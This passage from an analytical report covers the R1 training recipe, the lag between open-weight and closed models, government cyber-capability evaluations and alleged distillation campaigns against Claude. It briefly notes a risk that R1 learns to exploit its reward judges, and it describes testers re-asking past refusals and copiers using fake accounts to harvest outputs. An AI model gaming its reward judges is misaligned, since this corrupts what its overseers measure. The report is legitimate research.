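3. It had the resulting model answer many questions and kept about 600,000 correct solutions. It added 200,000 examples of writing and other general tasks, then fine-tuned the base model afresh on the whole set.
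4. It applied GRPO again for 1,700 steps. In the last 400 it added rewards from models that judge how helpful and harmless an answer is. More steps of this kind risked teaching R1 to exploit the judges.

R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, but it scored 83% on a test of following instructions, compared with R1-Zero's 47%. The extra training stages mostly made a model that was already good at solving problems more pleasant to use, so a lab copying the method only for mathematics could skip most of them.

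### Rebuilding R1

DeepSeek released R1's weights under a licence that also lets others train on the model's outputs (Interconnects, *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*). It did not release the training data or most of the settings. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the attempts to fill these gaps over the following months.

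The quickest replication was TinyZero, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, announced on 24 January, four days after R1. They used reinforcement learning to teach a model with 3 billion parameters a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model began to check and revise its attempts, and the team said the computing cost under $30. TinyZero was far less capable than R1 in general, but it confirmed that the central idea worked outside DeepSeek.

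Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, launched Open-R1 in late January to rebuild in public the data and code DeepSeek had not released. Its first large dataset contained 220,000 maths problems with solutions written by R1. Other groups made similar collections, and two of them used theirs to train Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. The resulting models, AM and Light-R1, scored 72.7% and 73.0% on the AIME, compared with the 72.6% DeepSeek had reached at the same size with its own data. Only Light-R1's developers reported checking properly for test problems in the training data, so their score is better evidence. These projects replaced DeepSeek's dataset, but they relied on a finished R1 to write the solutions and did not show that outsiders could repeat the reinforcement learning.

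*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tested that directly. The team applied plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B and scored 30 on the AIME. DeepSeek had scored 47 with the same base model. The team suspected that DeepSeek's paper omitted critical details, and looked for its own fixes:

| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36 |
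| + raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| + give every token equal weight | 42 |
| + skip questions that the model always or never gets right | 50 |
| DeepSeek's own run | 47 |

Most of these fixes are easy to understand once somebody has found them. The last one drops questions on which every advantage is zero, so each update uses only questions the model can learn from. Equal weighting matters because plain GRPO averages within each answer first, so a token in a long answer counts for less than one in a short answer. Raising the clipping limit encourages variety. With ε at 0.2, a token the model would choose 1% of the time can rise only to 1.2% in one update, so unusual but useful choices become common only slowly and the model's answers become too alike.

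The 17-point gap between plain GRPO and DeepSeek's run is only a rough measure of how much the missing details mattered, because the DAPO team trained on mathematics alone, while DeepSeek's run also included code and science. The DAPO team published its result, with code and data, on 17 March, eight weeks after R1's release, so DeepSeek's omissions delayed a strong industrial team by at most about two months.

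DeepSeek disclosed many of the settings in September 2025, when Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* calls R1 the first large language model to go through peer review. The new version and its supplement gave the learning rate, the group size (16 answers to each of 32 questions per step), the length limits, the cost and a breakdown of the training problems, including 26,000 mathematics problems and 17,000 programming contest questions. DeepSeek also posted samples of the data.

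One of the new numbers is the clipping limit, ε, which DeepSeek set to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning. That let a word's probability rise as much as elevenfold before clipping took effect, and the lower limit never applied, because a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative. Guo and colleagues warn that a tighter limit can hurt performance. The DAPO team had discovered the same problem six months earlier and raised its upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, a much smaller change. Both teams also let the model move far from where it started. DeepSeek did this by replacing the reference copy every 400 steps, and the DAPO team did it by removing the drift penalty.

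### What the hint and the recipe were each worth

The companies that built reasoning models with only a hint of o1's method already had strong general models, large numbers of chips and people who had used reinforcement learning on language models. They mainly lacked evidence that the approach was worth a serious effort, and OpenAI's scores and charts provided it. DeepSeek's paper came too late to explain their first reasoning models. Google and Alibaba had released theirs by December, and Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet only five weeks after R1, so the paper can have had little influence on that model, though it may have influenced later ones.

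Smaller groups appear to have needed the recipe more. Alibaba had released the weights of its Qwen2.5 models in September 2024, a week after o1's announcement, so the models that TinyZero and DAPO built on were freely available four months before R1. Money was not the obstacle to a $30 experiment either. These groups did not know that a simple check of the final answer would be enough, without search or a grader for every step. Some of them may have been experimenting already, in which case the four-day gap between R1 and TinyZero makes the paper look more helpful than it was. But the burst of projects in the weeks after the paper's release is hard to explain without it.

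Even so, DeepSeek could not have kept the idea from these groups for long. Within days, Moonshot published a paper on Kimi k1.5 that also described reinforcement learning without search or step-by-step grading. Without DeepSeek's paper, outsiders would have lost some detail and perhaps a few weeks. They would have lost more without R1's weights, because Moonshot did not release k1.5's weights, and Open-R1 and similar projects needed a strong open model to write their solutions. R1 also showed its complete chain of thought, whereas o1 gave users only a brief summary, as Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* notes.

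OpenAI's secrecy probably delayed its main rivals by less than the four months between o1 and R1. If OpenAI had published the full method in September, DeepSeek could have skipped its failed experiments with search and graders, but it would still have needed V3 and time to train on top of it. A reasonable guess is that publication would have saved DeepSeek one or two months. University groups might have saved nearly the whole four months, since they already had open models to work with. OpenAI used some of that time to move ahead, and in December, a month before R1 appeared, it announced o3, a stronger successor to o1. Epoch AI believes o3 used ten times as much computing power as o1 for reasoning training.

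## Followers of closed models since GPT-4: how far they trail when little is published

By the time OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it had been withholding the methods behind its best models for a year and a half. Google DeepMind also became more guarded. Even so, in most measurements since 2024, the best open-weight model has matched the best closed model from roughly two to eight months earlier. The shortest lags come from public tests, and followers are probably further behind on unfamiliar work.

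### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind stopped publishing

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a long technical report that gave its test scores but not its size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data or training method. OpenAI attributed these omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

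OpenAI still disclosed in its GPT-4 report that it had predicted parts of the model's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Rivals could conclude that a much larger training run would be worthwhile and that small experiments could forecast the result, but they had to find the design themselves.

Google DeepMind kept publishing, but more slowly. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. According to the current and former researchers it cited, the reasons were mainly commercial, as the company did not want to give competitors useful ideas or make its Gemini models look bad.

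Most estimates put the best open-weight models less than six months behind the best closed models on public tests. When a paper appears after a six-month embargo, developers of open-weight models have often already matched the closed models that were on sale when the researchers finished writing it. The paper can still help them build their next model.

### How Epoch AI measures a lag

No single benchmark is much use for comparing GPT-4 with a model of 2026. New models get nearly everything right on the old tests, and old models get nearly everything wrong on the new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by estimating a capability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark at the same time. It assumes that

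expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−steepness × (capability − difficulty)))

Steepness is how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the steepness were 0.2, a model 5 points above that difficulty should score 73% and one 5 points below it 27%. A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Epoch AI can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests. It set the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150.

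In October 2025 Epoch AI compared the best score of any model over time with the best score of any open-weight model, and measured how many months later open-weight models reached each level. The average lag since January 2023 was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3. Epoch AI counted a follower as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. By that rule, DeepSeek-V2 (125 points) caught up with GPT-4 (126 points) after about 14 months.

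GPT-4 was unusually hard to match, even for a rich competitor that kept its own weights private. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which scored 127 on the same index, came out almost 12 months after GPT-4. The open-weight follower took only about two months longer.

At other times the lag disappeared. Epoch AI rated Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, as level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, rated the same model much lower. On its average of four benchmarks, Llama 3.1-405B was the first open model to close the gap with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was more than a year older. SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek-V3 then roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. The measured lag can therefore depend as much on the choice of tests as on the follower.

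Epoch AI used a different method for its May 2026 update. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the overall leader was not significantly better. It tested significance by randomly redrawing the benchmark scores many times and recalculating the index each time. If the open-weight model beat the older leader in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch AI counted it as caught up.

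The average lag was four months under the 5% rule, which favors followers because it counts a model as level even if it loses 95 times out of 100. The lag rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the leader's.

The choice of rule matters for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 (plausible range 148 to 159). Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, had scored 153.5. K2.6 had not caught up under the strict rule, but its two-point shortfall could easily count as a tie under the generous rule.

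The increase from 3.5 months to four is weak evidence that followers fell further behind, because four months is well within the first estimate's interval and the two estimates were made with different procedures. In May the average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.5.

### Shorter lags in a more secretive field

An open-weight model matched GPT-4 in 14 months even though OpenAI kept the method secret, while an openly shared equivalent of GPT-3 took about two years to appear after OpenAI published its method. By 2024 far more companies had large numbers of chips and engineers who had trained big models, and they could start from one another's open-weight models and papers. Secrecy did not make followers faster, and they might have been faster still if OpenAI had described GPT-4.

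DeepSeek-V3 gives a rough idea of how well one follower kept up with better algorithms. It appeared 21 months after GPT-4, scored 133 against GPT-4's 126, and used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. That is about a sixth of the compute. If the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every eight months, the long-run rate mentioned earlier, then 21 months should reduce it by a factor of

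2^(21/8) ≈ 6.2

DeepSeek therefore improved at least as fast as the long-run trend, while frontier companies were publishing less. The comparison doesn't show whether DeepSeek found the improvements itself or learned them from others.

Closed developers trail each other by less than open-weight developers trail them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched Gemini 3 Pro on the index 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro came out, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher than both after 79 days. No company can build a leading model in 23 days, so OpenAI must have had GPT-5.2 nearly finished when Gemini 3 Pro was released. Much of the apparent rapid following among the leading developers is parallel work, and publishing or hiding Gemini's method in November could hardly have affected it.

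### Lags counted in days

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a simpler method and a different index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis maintains to compare models over time. For each important open-weight model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

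| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because no better open-weight model appeared.

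Measurements on release day therefore show followers' shortest lag. If a new open-weight leader arrives every 90 days, and each is 60 days behind at release, the lag grows from 60 to 150 days between releases and averages 105. Epoch AI's 2026 figure is an average of this kind, which is one reason it is longer than K3.1 Pro's 64 days.

Both methods measure past lags. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models on 3 December with a score of 368, 31 points above K3.1 Pro, and we cannot infer from the 93 days when an open-weight model will reach that score. If the leaders have sped up and the followers have not, the wait will be longer than the lags measured so far.

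### Cyberattack skills

General indexes mix harmless skills with dangerous ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures hacking ability separately. A developer can monitor a closed model, ban a user or withdraw the model, but it has none of these controls over a model whose weights people have downloaded. AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to fix weaknesses, using the best closed models, before attackers have similar models without safeguards.

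In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, based on two kinds of test. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Their difficulty ranged from suitable for people with some technical background to suitable for specialists with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

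The second test, called The Last Ones, was a simulated attack on a company network. The model has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best model at hacking even when it was new.

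AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it ran few such simulations and could not tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or for lack of planning. In Import AI (2026), Jack Clark connects the longer lag to a broader weakness of open-weight models, which can look strong but generalise less well. Clark, who defended OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, later co-founded Anthropic and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but AISI's own results show the same pattern.

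The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with a weaker, cheaper model. The open-weight models' safeguards were rarely an obstacle. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and AISI asked again.

Other measurements give similar lags. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research, using 291 tasks, found open models 5.7 months behind. Lyptus also found that the length of hacking task a leading model can handle had been doubling every 5.7 months, so open models could handle tasks about half as long as the closed leaders.

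Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, led the open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability and matched the scores of the leading closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. This lag is at the upper end of AISI's range. AISI had warned that its figure might not last, because the models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before two closed models made unusually large jumps in April 2026. Open-weight models assessed in October had to make up those jumps too.

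Attackers may not need the best model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. For a task like this, when an open-weight model becomes good enough matters much more than how far it trails the leader at that moment.

### The lag between the United States and China

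The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the open-weight lag also roughly measures how far China trails the United States. Including China's closed models would have changed that measure little in April 2026, when Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150 on Epoch AI's index and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored almost 152.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on a range of benchmarks that spring and judged it to be about eight months behind the frontier. AISI had found the same model only five months behind on short hacking tasks and more than seven months behind on the network attack, so the three government estimates differ by at least three months.

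By Raschka's count, the best Chinese model was 93 days behind in December. That figure and CAISI's 8 months cover different models and different tests, so the difference between them is not evidence that China gained five months on the United States in half a year. A reasonable range for the lag in late 2026 is three to eight months, with the shorter figures coming from public benchmarks.

American developers are well ahead of Chinese ones, but only with closed models. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in December, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further back than K3.1 Pro. Releasing weights therefore does not explain why Chinese developers are slower.

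### Who caught up with Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at hacking that the company kept it from general release. AISI's findings, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), provide a clear standard for judging when followers catch up. The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

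Average progress in the simulated network attack shows how far others had come by July:

| Model | Announced or released | Weights | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Closed | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Closed, not on general release | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Open | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open | 17 |
| Leading US models in the July comparison | by July 2026 | Closed | 28.5 |

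Rivals with closed models caught up quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, and AISI named it and Mythos Preview as the two models behind that month's jump in hacking ability. By July, according to TechInformed, four closed models that anyone could use had finished the network attack, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. Anthropic's restraint therefore kept this level of ability off the market for somewhere between two weeks and three and a half months. OpenAI was plainly close to it already. These companies could still monitor their users, which makes releasing a closed model less dangerous than publishing weights.

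AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, the best open-weight model of July, just before its weights were due to be released. They found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On average it completed 17 steps of a network attack, five fewer than Mythos Preview.

The gap was wider in a test of whether models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 24% and the leading US models 76%. The US models took full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 never did. The testers had switched off the US models' external safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models.

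The evidence for the autumn is less direct. In June, Z.ai's chief executive predicted that the company's GLM series would reach the class of Mythos before the first quarter of 2027 (Udinmwen, 2026, *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns*). GLM-5.3 may have reached that class sooner. In mid-October, Epoch AI found it level with the closed models of 6 to 7 months before, between mid-March and mid-April, and Anthropic announced Mythos in the middle of that period.

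Kimi K3.1 Pro is another candidate. On the general index that Raschka used, it was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released almost five months after announcing Mythos Preview. But a model can do well on that index and still be weak at hacking. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on it but did badly at building attacks. Neither GLM-5.3's result nor K3.1 Pro's comes from The Last Ones, so it is uncertain whether either model could match Mythos Preview's 22 steps.

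If either model matches Mythos Preview, the open-weight lag was at most about seven months, from 7 April to the release of K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. That would be consistent with Epoch AI's cyber figure. Defenders had those months to use closed models to find and repair flaws. Anthropic's decision to limit access was only partly responsible for the delay, because the open-weight developers still had to build a model this strong themselves.

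### Why followers may be further behind than they look

Nearly all of these lags are measured from the date a closed model went on sale. Epoch AI and Raschka both point out that a leader may have a better model in-house. Raschka measures Amazon Ergo's lag from 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. If Mythos Preview could already have earned the same score on 7 April, Ergo was almost eight months behind rather than six.

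Followers hold models back too, which partly offsets this. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights to finish safety work. But the largest closed developers probably hold back more, since they can use their best models for their own research without selling them.

Training to benchmarks also shortens the lags. Developers can train a model on the questions in a public test, or keep adjusting it until its score rises, but they can't see the questions in a private test. In mid-2026, open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on nine public tests and by 8 to 10 months on eight private ones. For each test, the calculation counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each of a series of score thresholds.

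Some of the extra four months may come from how people run private tests. To keep the questions secret, testers often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and rent the open model from another company, where a faulty setup can lower its score. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, a mathematics test in the private group, which could raise the closed models' scores. All the tests classed as reasoning were also private, so the extra months may instead reflect open models being weaker at reasoning.

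Despite these problems, private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work. On Epoch AI's test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs, open-weight models were about 7 months behind in September 2026. CAISI's 8-month figure and the longer cyber lags are consistent with this. For work that a follower has not specifically trained for, a lag of 6 to 8 months is a better guess than 3 or 4.

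It is less clear whether followers are gaining. AISI found that their lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. But on the 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had since grown on both public and private tests. Hacking may be an exception, or DeepSeek and Z.ai may have put particular effort into programming, which helps with hacking.

A short lag also doesn't prove that a follower could have reached the same level alone. Some followers train on the answers of the models they are chasing, and The Decoder mentions this as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results at building attacks. Such a follower can stay a few months behind for years and still depend on the leader to go first.

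## Spread without publication: training on a rival's outputs, hiring its staff and stealing its secrets

Even if a leading lab publishes nothing, a rival can learn from it by training on its models' outputs, hiring its staff or stealing its files. Training on outputs is the best documented of these routes, and it can probably cut the computing power a rival needs several-fold. An American jury has convicted an engineer of stealing Google's secrets, and xAI has accused former employees of taking its secrets, but neither case has established that a rival used the secrets to build a better model.

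### Training on probabilities and training on text

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. Distillation originally meant training a smaller model, the student, to match all of a stronger model's probabilities. Epoch AI points out that people now also use the word loosely for training on the stronger model's finished text, which is usually all that a customer of a closed model can see.

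Suppose that after some phrase the stronger model gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Training on the full probabilities adjusts the student to reduce

error = −(0.6 × log q₁ + 0.3 × log q₂ + 0.1 × log q₃)

where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the student's own probabilities for the same tokens. The error is smallest when they are also 60%, 30% and 10%, so one example teaches the student all three figures. A student that trains on text sees only the token the stronger model happened to pick. If that was the second one, the error is just −log q₂.

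Averaged over many samples, the two errors are the same, so both kinds of training have the same target, but training on text needs far more examples. Even after 100 samples of the same phrase, an estimate of the 30% would typically be off by four or five percentage points, and most longer phrases never appear twice.

Training on text does have practical advantages. The two models don't have to split words into the same tokens, and the follower can discard wrong answers before training. If the text includes a chain of thought, the student also trains on the stronger model's reasoning.

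### How much a student picks up

DeepSeek tested this on its own model. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from R1 and published their scores:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (mathematics) | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Copy in Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Copy in Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
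| Copy in Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Copy in Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek used about 800,000 written examples for this training, although a footnote in Epoch AI's article describes it as training on full probabilities. The scores are therefore a fair guide to what a rival could do with text alone. At about 5,000 tokens each, the examples came to 4 billion tokens, less than a thirtieth of one per cent of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

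The largest copy scored within about seven points of R1 on the AIME. DeepSeek also trained the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, but it scored only 47%, so imitating a stronger model worked much better for a model of this size. The smallest copy reached most of R1's score on MATH, an easier test, but little more than a third of its score on the AIME.

Epoch AI compared the copies with ordinary Qwen models to estimate how much pretraining compute the copying had saved. The saving was several-fold on GPQA and at least a hundredfold on MATH. Because the two results differed so much, Epoch AI distrusted single tests and looked for models that had kept their abilities across many subjects. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used other improvements besides distillation, so the copying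 can account for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time.

Epoch AI tentatively guesses from this that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of skills. The evidence is patchy, since one case measures tokens and another parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute. Distilled models may also do better on familiar tests than on other work, and the mini models are often worse at recalling facts. Epoch AI also cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's point that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well across many kinds of task. So even if a rival's answers give a follower a good start, it still has to build the problems, the checking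 programs and the rest of the training system.

### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. On 23 February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers of getting access anyway, through resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, all three targeted Claude's strongest skills, such as programming and using software tools.

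According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude for more than collecting answers to imitate. It had Claude grade other answers against a list of criteria, which supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning, and write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. A rival can therefore get a usable substitute for a model's chain of thought even if the developer hides the real one. When Anthropic released a model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

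The numbers then grew. In a June letter to US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, through 25,000 fake accounts, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. Anthropic's September report attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives its counts for five of them. Because the periods differ, the table also shows a daily average:

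| Developer | Exchanges, at least | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Alibaba's total is more than five times the June figure. Either the traffic rose sharply that summer or Anthropic later recognised more of it as Alibaba's.

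Lambert suggests that an average exchange might contain 10,000 tokens. On that assumption, MiniMax collected 130 billion tokens, over thirty times as much text as DeepSeek needed for the copies of R1. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would amount to only 1.5 billion tokens, too few to explain much of its progress up to February. The July traffic, at around 120 billion tokens in two weeks, could have noticeably improved a later model.

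Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It also says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched the timing of MiniMax's traffic to that company's product plans. The post describes this evidence but doesn't reproduce it, so outsiders can't verify the attribution from it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation and a political one, because it argues that Chinese progress made by distillation should not count as evidence against American export controls on chips. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how many of them a developer trained on, or how much its model improved as a result.

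### Washington's response and Beijing's

American officials took up the complaint in April. On 22 April a House committee advanced a bill that would publicly list companies responsible for such copying and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day the White House science office released a memorandum telling agencies to share intelligence with American developers. The Next Web notes that the memorandum was not a binding regulation and came with no sanctions. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and trade blacklisting would be "on the table" for industrial-scale covert copying, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

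The most detailed official accusation came on 8 September. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It advises American companies to watch for unusual usage, share information, and subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers.

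In their advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI list Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly copied to train V3 and R1. But R1 came out in January 2025, a month before Claude 3.7 and about seven months before GPT-5. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

The timing is more plausible for Moonshot, which the agencies accuse of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026 and government testers had K3 in July, so Moonshot had less than eight weeks. That would be too short to pretrain a leading model, but long enough to train on a rival's answers in the second stage of training. If the accusation is right, Moonshot used Fable 5 to improve a model it had already mostly built.

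According to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), American officials also said in the April memorandum that copiers cannot reproduce the full capabilities of the American originals. Copying could still be central to a company's strategy even if the copies fall short, as DeepSeek's copies of R1 did. But EconoTimes notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much of China's AI progress depended on copying.

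China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies on these grounds. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment on the June accusation, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). DeepSeek had responded to earlier suspicions about its use of OpenAI's models in its *Nature* paper on R1, writing that V3's pretraining data contained no deliberately generated text but that some of the web pages it collected included answers from OpenAI's models.

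American developers build on Chinese work too. According to an Associated Press report carried by the radio station WYSU (2026), the maker of Cursor, a popular American programming tool, acknowledged basing its latest product on an open-weight Moonshot model. But Moonshot had chosen to release that model, whereas Anthropic's complaint is about customers who hid their identities and broke its terms.

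Leading developers can do something about this route. EconoTimes reports that in October Anthropic said its new safeguards had cut the data copiers could collect by 90% to 99%, while blocking fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. These are Anthropic's own early results and cover only its own service. A copier can turn to another company's model, which is presumably why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up a way to coordinate against distillation. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) criticises this arrangement. It is too soon to see the safeguards' effect on how far open-weight models lag, because developers had probably collected most of the data for their October and November releases before the safeguards took effect.

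### Engineers who change employers

In the summer of 2025 Meta tried to catch up by recruiting researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. One of them, Trapit Bansal, had worked on the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's o1. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta executives disputed this.

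The pay shows that Meta valued experience it could not get from papers, but does not show what the recruits told their new colleagues. The team was strong but did not produce a leading model straight away, and in April 2026 Epoch AI was still waiting to see what would come of the hiring.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has alleged something more specific. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, an early engineer, claiming that he had copied confidential files about Grok to a personal device around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI itself for allegedly recruiting xAI staff in order to obtain its secrets, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed that complaint, while allowing xAI to file a new version, because it did not adequately allege that OpenAI itself had done anything wrong. The suits therefore describe files that xAI says an employee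 took. They have not established that any of the contents reached OpenAI's models.

The criminal conviction that Toner mentioned to the Senate is firmer evidence. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began uploading confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and took thousands of pages over about a year. The files described Google's AI chips and the systems that let thousands of chips work together on one training run. While still at Google, he discussed a senior post with one Chinese company and founded another. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

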